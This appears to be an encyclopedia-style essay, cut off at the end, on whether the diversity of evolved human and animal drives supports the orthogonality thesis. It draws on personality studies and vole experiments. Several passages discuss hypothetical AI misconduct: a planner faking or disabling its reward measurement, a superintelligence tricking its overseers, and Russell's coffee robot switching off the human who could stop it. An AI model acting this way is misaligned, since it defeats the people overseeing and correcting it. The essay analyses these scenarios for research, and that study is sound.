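# Evolved diversity of drives as evidence for the orthogonality thesis, and the narrow-band objection

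## The orthogonality thesis and what evolved minds could show about it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary separately. A very intelligent agent might therefore have kind goals, cruel goals, or goals that people would find pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis, and it has become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. People usually cite it against the view that a machine clever enough to threaten anyone would also be clever enough to work out the right morality and follow it.

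Most of the case for the orthogonality thesis is abstract reasoning about agents and goals, but a smaller part starts from observation. Humans want many different things, other animals want different things again, and natural selection produced them all. If minds with a common origin can differ this much in their motives, perhaps intelligence does not determine motives. However, these minds are all related, and people dispute how much we can learn from them about a mind that did not evolve.

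### What the thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." He meant that nearly any level of intelligence "could in principle" be combined with nearly any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whether or not the ends are good. To show how much this definition leaves out, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit: a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis requires only that such a man could still plan his life flawlessly.

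A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal, as money does for most people. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. So two agents can behave alike for a long time and still have quite different final goals.

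Organisms also have drives, which are built-in motives such as hunger, care for offspring or the wish for rank. Natural selection favoured hunger because hungry animals left more descendants, but a hungry animal eats because it wants food, not in order to leave descendants. Drives can therefore serve as evidence about final goals.

Defenders of the thesis admit that it has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013) defends a slightly narrower version for this reason in *General purpose intelligence*. Its online draft excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to use.

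### Three claims under one name

The phrase "could in principle" is very broad. Jessica Taylor points out in the essay *the obliqueness thesis* that an agent might exist, in the mathematical sense, for every pairing of intelligence and goal, but that some pairings are far more natural and likely than others. At least three different claims are called the "orthogonality thesis".

The weakest version of the thesis is that an agent could exist with almost any pairing of intelligence level and final goal. In a footnote, Bostrom commits only to this version. Even if most pairings are logically possible, it may not be easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal one likes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adopts a similarly modest version, in which developers who succeed in training a very capable system are not guaranteed that it will have any particular final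 goal, including human welfare.

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake need not be any more twisted, complicated or inefficient than an agent with nicer goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article built on the formulations of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this by imagining that aliens will pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and the agent would face the same planning problem. The only obstacles are those in the goal itself. For example, nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they are paid.

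Another claim is statistical. Among the agents that actually come to exist, an observer would learn nothing about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. In symbols, P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal). Whether this is true depends on who or what makes the agents, how, and for what purpose. The strong form does not imply it, because two goals could be equally easy to install while every developer installs the same one.

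People often go from arguing that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible to reasoning as if the two were unrelated. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses advocates of work on AI risk of this mistake and partly blames the word "orthogonal", which many people read as "uncorrelated". In a small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. When Cooper reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the poll mostly shows that the wording matters.

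The slide also appears in scholarly writing. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes the thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals are "largely independent". Even Armstrong opens an abstract by describing the two as independent, before arguing for a narrower claim.

In 2012, the year of Bostrom's paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel allowed that the thesis might be true but asked why anyone should care about possibility "in principle" (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, with Luke Muehlhauser). He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world levels of intelligence will correlate strongly with particular kinds of goal. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complained that people defend a version of the thesis that is true but useless, then apply one that is useful but implausible. That seems a fair description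 of the risk, but it criticizes careless use of the thesis and does not refute the claim about possibility.

Evolved minds are better evidence for some of these claims than for others. A single living creature proves that its own combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but even many creatures can't prove that an unobserved combination is. Evolved minds are poor evidence about how hard it is to build a mind with a particular goal, such as maximising paperclips, because natural selection was not an attempt to build one, so the absence of such minds doesn't show that building them is hard. Testing whether intelligence and goals are independent would require a sample of minds that varied widely in intelligence and came from the same process as the minds in question.

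### The evolved diversity argument and the narrow-band objection

The rival to the orthogonality thesis is the convergence thesis, the view that sufficiently intelligent agents end up with one final goal or one of a small set. The evolved diversity argument is an argument against convergence, and only its last step draws a conclusion about orthogonality.

1. Humans and many other animals are intelligent to some degree. They predict, plan and choose means to ends.
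2. Their final goals differ widely, although natural selection produced all of them.
3. If intelligence pushed agents towards one final goal or a small set, the more intelligent of these minds would not differ so widely.
4. So intelligence, at least in the range evolution has reached, does not push agents towards one final goal or a small set.
5. Without that pressure, more or less any final goal could go with more or less any level of intelligence.

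Writers usually make this argument in passing, by listing odd human passions or remarking that orangutans are clever and live mostly alone. The fullest version, Armstrong's survey of human motives, is one step in a longer argument about what engineers could build. The same evidence is also read the opposite way. The wiki article *orthogonality thesis* quotes Armstrong's suggestion that researchers may expect superintelligent agents to converge because most humans have similar values.

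The weak step in the argument is the move from 4 to 5. Armstrong's draft distinguishes convergence from a milder thesis called incompleteness, which holds that there are some goals no human-designed superintelligence could have. Incompleteness is enough to contradict orthogonality, at least for the minds that people could build. A wide range of goals among animals could refute convergence without counting against incompleteness.

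The narrow-band objection targets this gap. The name is a description, not an established term, and the objection, like the argument it answers, mostly appears in passing. Its premises are as follows.

1. Every mind in the sample came from natural selection on one planet, and natural selection favours motives that help a body stay alive and reproduce.
2. Those shared conditions limit which final goals turn up in the sample.
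3. Engineers make AI systems by a different process, which need not impose the same limits.
4. So the variety in the sample is weak evidence about the goals of minds outside it.

The best statements of these premises come from defenders of orthogonality. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) quotes Yudkowsky's description of a huge map of possible minds, where all humans fit in a tiny circle, all biological life fits in a larger but still tiny circle, and the rest of the map is everything else. Bostrom also treats humans as a tight cluster. *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, includes a dialogue between two birds. One of them thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species, but is less hopeful about a machine because the process of making it is so different.

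These writers use the map of possible minds to argue that a space so large must contain minds with almost any goal. Arbital calculates that if a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. But the article concedes that a sceptic could make the same argument for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and concludes that to someone not already persuaded, size supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. Evolved minds seemed to offer better evidence because they are actual cases, but a defender who also uses the map has already accepted that these cases come from a small corner of the space.

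The objection does not imply that few goals lie outside the band, or that they resemble the goals inside it. Cooper observes that when every known instance of something has a common cause, this supports two opposite guesses. One is that a different cause might have produced something quite different. The other is that only that cause, or a close copy of it, can produce the thing at all. If the second guess is right, the band is narrow because minds outside it are hard or impossible to make.

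### An illustration with numbers

A toy calculation helps to show where the evidence does its work. The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Take three hypotheses:

- C: intelligence forces one set of final goals.
- B: intelligence allows many final goals, but only of biological kinds.
- O: intelligence allows almost any final goal.

A middle option has a precedent in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which pictures a machine that revises its own goals as a point moving through the space of possible goals, and asks where it could come to rest. Under orthogonality it could settle at most of these points, and under the strictest moral convergence at only one. An intermediate number is also conceivable. Hypothesis B is one version of this intermediate view, and something like it would be true if, as Cooper suggests,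 no mind can model social behaviour well without some genuine sense of social responsibility. Another version is that only certain goals, possibly excluding humane ones, can stay stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves. Arbital reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives this some probability.

Suppose each of the three hypotheses starts with a probability of one third, and the observed variety of drives has probability 0.05 if C is true and 0.9 if either B or O is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The starting thirds cancel, so C ends up with 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 3%, and B and O get about 49% each.

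So the variety counts heavily against convergence but does not help us choose between B and O. Observing more animals would not help either, because both hypotheses predict nearly the same animals. Even if almost any goal is possible, natural selection would still produce creatures that care about food, safety and mates, because creatures that cared only about paperclips would leave no offspring. Someone who would expect stranger animals than those on Earth if O were true would give the observed variety a probability below 0.9 under O, and the evidence would then favour B slightly.

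A convergence theorist will object to the 0.05. That figure rests on the assumption that if intelligence forces a set of goals, the effect would already be visible in people and animals, but perhaps no evolved mind is intelligent enough to have converged. A commenter on Armstrong's draft described how this might work. Suppose that improving oneself past a certain level takes a kind of philosophical ability that also reliably leads its owner to settle on some goal G. Then all agents past the threshold share G, while those below it have many different goals. Armstrong replied that this was very unlikely but not impossible; the commenter thought "very unlikely" was too strong.

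In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) uses an analogy to defend convergence against the example of clever psychopaths. Clever people disagree about physicalism about the mind, roughly the view that the mind is physical, but nobody infers from this that a perfectly rational being could not settle the question.

Suppose this answer is good enough to raise the 0.05 to 0.6. The results change a good deal for C.

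| Hypothesis | Start | Result if C gives the variety 0.05 | Result if C gives it 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: one set of goals | 33% | 3% | 25% |
| B: biological kinds only | 33% | 49% | 37.5% |
| O: almost any goal | 33% | 49% | 37.5% |

At 0.9 the evidence would not change C at all. The sample is narrow in intelligence as well as in goals. It includes no minds more intelligent than the smartest humans, and the dispute is mostly about minds much more intelligent than that.

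But if the threshold lies above every mind that has ever evolved, then nothing about evolved minds can be evidence for convergence either. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that humans have overcome some of their evolved instincts through rational reflection, and takes this as a sign of what a much more intelligent machine would do. If people are intelligent enough for their moral progress to be evidence, their lasting differences are evidence too, and the figure for C has to come back down from 0.6.

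## Human motives as evidence

Armstrong opens *General purpose intelligence* with scientists and mathematicians, the people most likely to come to mind as highly intelligent. Their politics and morals vary widely. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was on the left and the mathematician John von Neumann on the right. Armstrong calls Charles Darwin very humanitarian, Isaac Newton vindictive and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral. His examples of real evil include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's germ-warfare experiments on prisoners. He admits that many other scientists held the conventional views of their society. He takes the examples as a hint that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics.

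Ishii alone would be enough to show that great intelligence, at least of the human sort, doesn't rule out cruelty, though a hand-picked list cannot show how often the two go together. It is less clear how much the list shows about final goals. Newton and Darwin may both have wanted to understand nature and be admired for it, and may have differed mainly in how they treated their rivals.

### From one person's goal to a machine's

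Armstrong's main survey of human motives comes later, where he asks what goals engineers could give an AI roughly as capable as a person. He lists foot fetishists, religious saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants", firefighters, conceptual artists and people who eat parts of their own bodies. He adds that crowds used to enjoy public executions and that players of the computer game The Sims still enjoy tormenting their characters. Biographies of famous people also show a wide range of motives, even though they leave out anyone whose motives kept them from rising in their society.

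From this he concludes that if even one human has ever had a goal, however strange, engineers who can build a human-level AI can build one with that goal. His clearest case is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain, which would copy that person's goals along with everything else. For other designs he argues only that it is likely. Evolution has already produced minds with these goals, so artificial evolution could do it again. Engineers will probably model AI on the human mind, the only general intelligence they have to study, and human goals are the ones they understand best.

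The argument works for emulations if they count as AI. But an emulated person is still a human mind in every respect that matters here, so the narrow-band objection applies to the copy as much as to the original. Armstrong has shown that AI systems could have any goal that a person has had, but showing that they could have other goals requires a separate argument.

The list may also overstate how many different final goals people have. Armstrong himself remarks that human instrumental goals seem far more varied than human final goals. A firefighter may want to protect people, or may want excitement, wages or the respect of the neighbours, and a few such drives could explain many occupations. A foot fetish is a better example of a final goal, because it is hard to explain as a means to anything else, but it is still sexual desire with an unusual object.

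Some people differ in the drives themselves. Sociopaths feel little of the compassion or guilt that most people feel, yet some of them hold down demanding jobs and plan years ahead. Autistic people's social motives can differ from the average in other ways, and they too can be highly capable. So being good at planning does not automatically give a mind ordinary compassion, and anyone who built a machine that learned as the brain does would probably have to add compassion deliberately. These differences are better evidence for the orthogonality thesis than the variety of people's hobbies and professions. However, sociopaths are still motivated by things most people want, such as money, status and excitement. A capable mind can evidently lack a common human drive, but this does not establish that it could have a drive unlike any human one.

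### Ability and motives in large samples

Testing whether intelligence and motives vary independently across people requires data from large groups, not individual cases. Psychologists have come close by measuring how intelligence correlates with personality traits. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled earlier studies to estimate how general mental ability correlates with dozens of these traits, after adjusting for the unreliability of the tests.

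| Trait | People in the pooled studies | Correlation with general mental ability |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 329,621 | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 345,165 | 0.01 |
| Extraversion | 393,929 | −0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 403,087 | −0.08 |
| Openness | 280,446 | 0.26 |
| Compassion (part of agreeableness) | 357,568 | 0.26 |
| Industriousness (part of conscientiousness) | 383,960 | 0.32 |

Most of the broad traits fit Armstrong's hint well. For example, cleverer people are on average neither more nor less agreeable than others. Compassion is an exception, but its correlation with intelligence depends heavily on which abilities and people one looks at. Stanek and Ones give a correlation of −0.07 between compassion and fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from about 42,000 people. The 0.26 correlation for compassion comes from only 17 samples with more than 350,000 people,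 so one or two huge samples probably dominate it. The largest sample in the database is Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones (2023) report that leaving it out changed most results little and tended to weaken those that did change.

Even with a correlation of 0.26, people of the same ability can vary widely in compassion. Suppose ability and compassion both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship. Someone two standard deviations above the mean in ability, roughly the top 2%, would on average be 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 standard deviations above the mean in compassion. About 30% of people at that level of ability would still be less compassionate than the average person.

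Other researchers have tested directly whether intelligence is related to malevolent traits. O'Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, analysed 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between intelligence and any of the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people). Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, analysed 143 studies and again found correlations close to zero for Machiavellianism and narcissism. Psychopathy had a slight negative correlation with intelligence (−0.075 in 34,253 people). Impulsive and criminal behaviour accounted for this result, while superficial charm and manipulation seemed unrelated to intelligence.

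Michels found a discordant correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence after combining the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people in total. Michels suspects that the individual studies covered too narrow a range of people to show the full effect, but gives more weight to the larger analysis. Combining samples can also create a correlation if the samples with higher average psychopathy happen to have lower average intelligence. I.Q. tests and psychopathy checklists given in prisons and clinics may not be the best guide to people in general.

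None of these traits is a final goal. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones define personality as what a person typically does, thinks and feels, not what the person ultimately wants. One industrious person may work for money and another for God. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, which pooled 60 studies, found that traits and values correlate in sensible ways, but usually not strongly.

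Questionnaires about values come closer to measuring final goals, because people report what matters to them in life. In *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, Anglim and Marty (2024) analysed responses to one such questionnaire and intelligence test results from 15,552 Australian adults applying for jobs. According to Hedrih's (2024) summary, *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, the more intelligent applicants tended to care more about self-direction, benevolence and universalism (concern for people in general and for nature), and less about security, tradition and conformity. The associations were weak, and job applicants have a reason to present themselves well.

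Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, studied 1,320 people and found that the more able participants gave weaker support to all six moral values on the questionnaire, including care and equality as well as loyalty, authority and purity, according to GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less about moral values*. This finding is compatible with the previous one, since a person can rate every moral value lower than other people do and still rank benevolence above tradition. Together, the two findings make it hard to argue that intelligence reliably moves people towards or away from kindness.

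The link between intelligence and values also depends on circumstances. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, describes research in which more intelligent children tended to become more socially progressive adults, but this depended heavily on whether they went to college. More intelligent people also tend to trust others more, but the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that this link is much weaker in lower-income countries. A convergence theorist could answer that college gives intelligent people time and material for reflection, and that a safe environment lets them learn what is true about others. If so, intelligence still needs the right surroundings to have these effects.

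Intelligence and goals are therefore not quite statistically independent even in people, if stated values are any guide to their goals, though for many traits they are close to it. Convergence is harder to test with these correlations. A correlation measures whether the average shifts as ability rises. If values converged, their spread would narrow, and the most intelligent people would resemble one another in their values more than average people do. A better test would compare the spread in the two groups.

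### How small is the human range?

The best-known illustration of the narrow-band objection is Bostrom's comparison of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the British television comedian Benny Hill, which he made for a different purpose. Bostrom writes that the two are "close neighbors" among all possible minds. Their personalities seem very far apart because people judge the distance on a scale they learned from other people. Someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose, and a microscope would show the same layers in the cortex and the same types of neuron.

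Bostrom uses the comparison to warn against anthropomorphism, or expecting a machine to want what people want. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. However, Armstrong calls the space of human motivations vast, while Bostrom calls the human cluster small, which is awkward for defenders of orthogonality.

Both can be right, because they compare human variety with different things. *General purpose intelligence* defines convergence as all superintelligences having goals from a set smaller than the present human range, and by that standard human variety is large. Compared with everything a mind could want, it may be tiny. But a defender cannot consistently argue that human experience is a poor guide to machines and also offer human variety as a broad sample of what minds can want. As in the earlier example with three hypotheses, variety inside a small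 cluster counts mainly against convergence.

Comparing the brains of Arendt and Hill may not show how much their goals differed. Bostrom grants in a footnote that differences which look small can have profound effects on function, so human goals could vary more than human anatomy. That would support the orthogonality thesis a little, because it would mean that a small change to a mind can make a large change to its goals. But Arendt and Hill presumably both wanted food, company and the good opinion of others. Whether their final goals were far apart depends on how the distance between goals is measured, and there is no agreed way to do that.

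The same problem affects the correlations. If researchers had found a strong correlation between intelligence and kindness in people, a defender of orthogonality could reply that it reflects how humans happen to be distributed within their small region of possible minds, and is little evidence about the whole. That seems right, but then a correlation near zero is also little evidence. Whether intelligence and kindness are correlated in people would still matter if the human pattern did extend to machines. Armstrong concludes that nobody can rely on an agent to be moral just because it is intelligent, but Cooper objects that people rely to some degree on many uncertain regularities.

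Pointing out how large the rest of the space is doesn't help much, given the concession that size alone supports only an "ultraweak" thesis. One commenter on Arbital compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, when in fact none does. The commenter also raised circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Agents with such preferences may exist somewhere in the space, but the preferences could limit how powerful they become. A defender replied that the size argument was only meant as a first step, to stop people asking what "AI" will want as if it were a single new species.

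### Goals beyond the human range

Armstrong and Arbital also make arguments that do not depend on humans being a representative sample. They start from one kind of capable planner and try to show that its abilities could serve goals no human has had.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong starts with a person who has a gun to their head. Such a person might do almost anything the gunman wanted, and do it carefully, because the alternative is death. The gun changes what the person works towards without changing how intelligent they are. Armstrong proposes to put both roles, gunman and victim, inside one AI. One part is a human-level planner whose top priority is staying in operation. The other part measures progress on some task, such as making paperclips, and punishes or erases the planner if there is too little. The measuring part can be quite stupid, since it doesn't have to plan.

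Whether making paperclips is a final goal of the AI, or only a means by which the planner survives, depends on how we define a goal. Under Armstrong's informal definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The whole system therefore has the goal of making paperclips, even though the planner inside it does not.

But the planner would be better off without the gun, so it has a reason to fake the measurements or disable the part that takes them. The better it is at planning, the more likely it is to succeed, and the system would then no longer have to make paperclips. Armstrong suggests that a planner anything like a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, like hostages who come to sympathise with their captors. That may be true, but it relies on a quirk of human psychology, and the argument was supposed to apply beyond human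 minds. The method also works only for goals that a program can measure, such as the number of paperclips, and human welfare is much harder to measure.

Armstrong also widens the range in other ways. He takes a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, but has no wish to meet the people saved, and replaces "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He calls this more speculative. It assumes that a goal is a separate part which engineers can swap while the rest of the motivation keeps working, but a wish to save lives may depend on sympathy, and there is nothing in a paperclip to sympathise with. He also suggests building an "anti-agent", whose only aim is to frustrate someone else's plans, as vengeful people sometimes try to do.

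Armstrong thinks that such methods could almost certainly produce a human-level AI with any goal people can understand. That is plausible for human-level systems and simple goals. He considers the thesis most vulnerable for superhuman AI. For such an AI, he suggests having a committee of human-level AIs, all dedicated to the chosen goal, check everything it does. He accepts that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick or seduce any such committee.

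Arbital's paid-paperclip argument avoids the hostage problem by replacing the threat with payment from aliens. The money explains why people would make paperclips, but it plays no part in working out which plan is best. People would still remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason in the same way. The argument assumes only that people can plan, so it doesn't matter how varied their goals are.

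A commenter objected that the example concerns how hard a goal is to achieve, not how hard it is to hold. The people in it want money because it buys food, comfort and status, and these ordinary human motives keep them working throughout. The example leaves open whether a bare desire for paperclips could organise a mind equally well. Arbital accepts that if agents had special difficulty in continuing to pursue paperclips, that would count against orthogonality.

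Its answer uses an imaginary pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people. Gandhi would refuse the pill, because he doesn't want murders to happen and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Similarly, an agent that wanted paperclips would avoid changing into one that wanted something else, since it would then make fewer paperclips. The commenter replied that this shows such an agent would try to keep its goal, but not that it could become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

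In the comments on Arbital, Christiano considered whether an agent's goals could make it less efficient. An agent might need constant effort to stop processes inside it from spreading for their own sake instead of serving its overall goal. Or perhaps large computations cannot be neutral between goals, so an agent with a complicated goal would have to do slightly more work than one with a simple goal. Yudkowsky's proposed test was whether a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the test required only 50% efficiency, though he would call that weaker version "very likely". He also thought that if orthogonality failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

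## Animals and imagined aliens as evidence

Animals differ from one another far more than people do, so they may show whether human-level intelligence could exist alongside drives that no human has. Charles Darwin considered this possibility in a thought experiment about bees.

### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect was about as powerful as a human's. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy for its companions. With a good memory, it would remember times when a brief desire such as hunger had overridden these more lasting instincts, and feel regret. Language would let the group tell each member how to behave, and habit would strengthen the pattern.

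But Darwin did not expect all such animals to agree about what is right. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

Darwin's bees come close to illustrating the orthogonality thesis, because he imagined them as intelligent as we are but with different values. However, he also thought that every intelligent social animal would develop some feeling of right and wrong, which is a limited kind of convergence. His argument does not cover an intelligent animal that lives alone. He supposed that lions and tigers feel sympathy for their own young but for no other animal.

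The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would want a milder way to control the population, in effect proposing that greater intelligence brings gentler values. Darwin answered in his second edition that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. His anthropology was crude, but infanticide shows that human intelligence does not guarantee a mild solution. The writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutality of bees moral, as the Darwin Correspondence Project recounts. He replied that bees acquired these instincts for the good of their community.

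Darwin's reply to Cobbe supports the narrow-band objection. The bees' duty to kill close relatives is shocking, but it serves the hive, much as parental love serves a family. Natural selection can evidently produce such a drive, but only where the killing brings an evolutionary advantage.

### Orangutans and the wish to dominate

In 2019 the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador used real animals to make a similar point in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people expect clever machines to seize power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win rank and so reproduce, but that intelligence doesn't create the wish to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative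 groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate.

The elephants are the better example. Males and females belong to the same species and presumably do not differ much in intelligence, so intelligence is unlikely to explain why only the males fight. LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone instead. They also say that people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but offer no data for this.

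LeCun returned to the argument in a later social media post, writing that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, but orangutans do not because they are not a social species. This contrast is slightly too simple, since the 2019 article mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. LeCun expects engineers to build AI that resembles a brilliant political staffer with no wish to take the politician's place.

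Writers on AI risk usually cite orthogonality as a reason to worry. LeCun and Zador instead use the variety of animal drives to reassure people. They add a premise from the narrow-band objection, that machines did not go through natural selection and so need not have the survival instinct it gave animals. They conclude that a machine's intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it". This is reassuring only if people set the right goals and those goals don't give the machine a reason to seek power.

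The AI researcher Stuart Russell argued for the last point in the online debate that followed, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan is to press the button, although nobody gave it any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

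Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a probability *p* of stopping the robot. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1, which is better whenever *p* is above zero. Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they will retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button leads to failure with probability *r*, the expected reward from pressing becomes 1 − *r*, and pressing is better only when *r* is smaller than *p*. Russell's conclusion therefore holds in his model but, as Zador argued, may not hold in the real world. But a more capable robot would be better at avoiding retaliation, which lowers *r*. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

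LeCun replied that the robot would lose its reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards or a way to correct the objective. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other.

The argument about orangutans is the only evidence from animals, and it is weak. An animal that lives mostly alone may gain little from ruling others, so it would have no instrumental reason to try. Instrumental goals also don't have to feel like drives to be effective. Bostrom points out that nobody would say a typical person has a "drive" to fill in a tax return, but people do it because it saves them trouble.

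The alignment researcher TurnTrout, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, later complained that both sides had missed the real issue, which was how likely it is, given the environment and a system's possible goals, that seeking power is the best plan or that the system learns to seek it. Orangutans and elephants provide little evidence about that probability. They are decent evidence that a clever animal can lack the wish to dominate for its own sake, which is all they need to show for the evolved diversity argument.

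### Changing one drive in a vole

It is hard to tell from comparisons between species whether one drive could change while everything else stayed the same, because species such as orangutans and chimpanzees differ in many ways besides their interest in rank. Experiments on voles come closer to testing this.

Prairie voles form lasting bonds with their mates, while the closely related meadow voles are solitary and promiscuous. Male prairie voles have many more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain's reward system. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into this region in 11 male meadow voles. Another 11 males received an unrelated gene there, and in 9 more the injection missed its target. In the first group, the treatment roughly tripled the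 density of receptors, bringing it close to a prairie vole's.

Each male spent 24 hours with a sexually receptive female. The researchers then tethered her and an unfamiliar female in separate chambers, let the male move freely for three hours, and recorded how long he huddled with each. All 11 treated males preferred their partner, compared with 12 of 20 controls, about what chance would give. If the treated males had shared the controls' 60% chance of preferring their partner, the probability of all 11 doing so would have been 0.6^11, or about 0.4%. The treated males did not spend significantly more time with the stranger than the controls did, so the treatment had not simply made them friendlier. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor, the preference disappeared, as it does in prairie voles.

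In a smaller test with six animals per group, the treated males approached pups sooner and stayed closer to them, but were no quicker to retrieve them and spent no more time licking, grooming or huddling with them. Attachment to a mate therefore seems at least partly separable from care for offspring, even though the two usually go together in prairie voles.

It is less clear that the drive can be separated from intelligence. Lim and colleagues did not test whether general learning or problem-solving stayed the same. The receptor also affects social memory. Mice without it have trouble telling individuals apart, and rats with extra receptors in another brain region remember other rats for longer. Lim and colleagues suggest that a bond forms when the brain links recognition of a particular female with the reward of mating, so the treatment may have changed what the voles could remember as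 well as what they wanted.

The difference between the species also involves more than one gene. In *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding*, the vast majority of the genes studied differed in activity between prairie and meadow voles that had never mated. In *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018) found that social behaviour varied widely even among male prairie voles, and that this variation was only weakly related to the density of vasopressin receptors.

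Removing a drive can be harder than adding one. Drugs that block the receptor for another hormone, oxytocin, prevent prairie voles from bonding, so researchers long believed that bonding required the receptor. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After a week together, males and females from all three lines still preferred to huddle with their partner rather than a stranger. They also cared for their young, although mothers without the receptor raised fewer and lighter pups.

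Other systems may compensate when an animal lacks the receptor from the start, or the earlier drugs may have affected more than their intended target. The receptor still matters to attachment. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* reports that the effects of losing it depend on sex: females without it are less friendly when they first investigate a new male, while males without it show more friendly interest in new females. Berendzen and colleagues did not measure general ability either.

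Together, the vole experiments suggest that a small change can strengthen a drive, but that several systems may support the same drive, so removing one part may not remove it. They do not show that one could install an arbitrary drive. Meadow voles already have the reward circuit and some of the receptors, and a few untreated males preferred their partner. Lim's team strengthened a drive that the species was already close to having, and attachment to a mate is a very ordinary biological goal.

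### What evolved minds have in common

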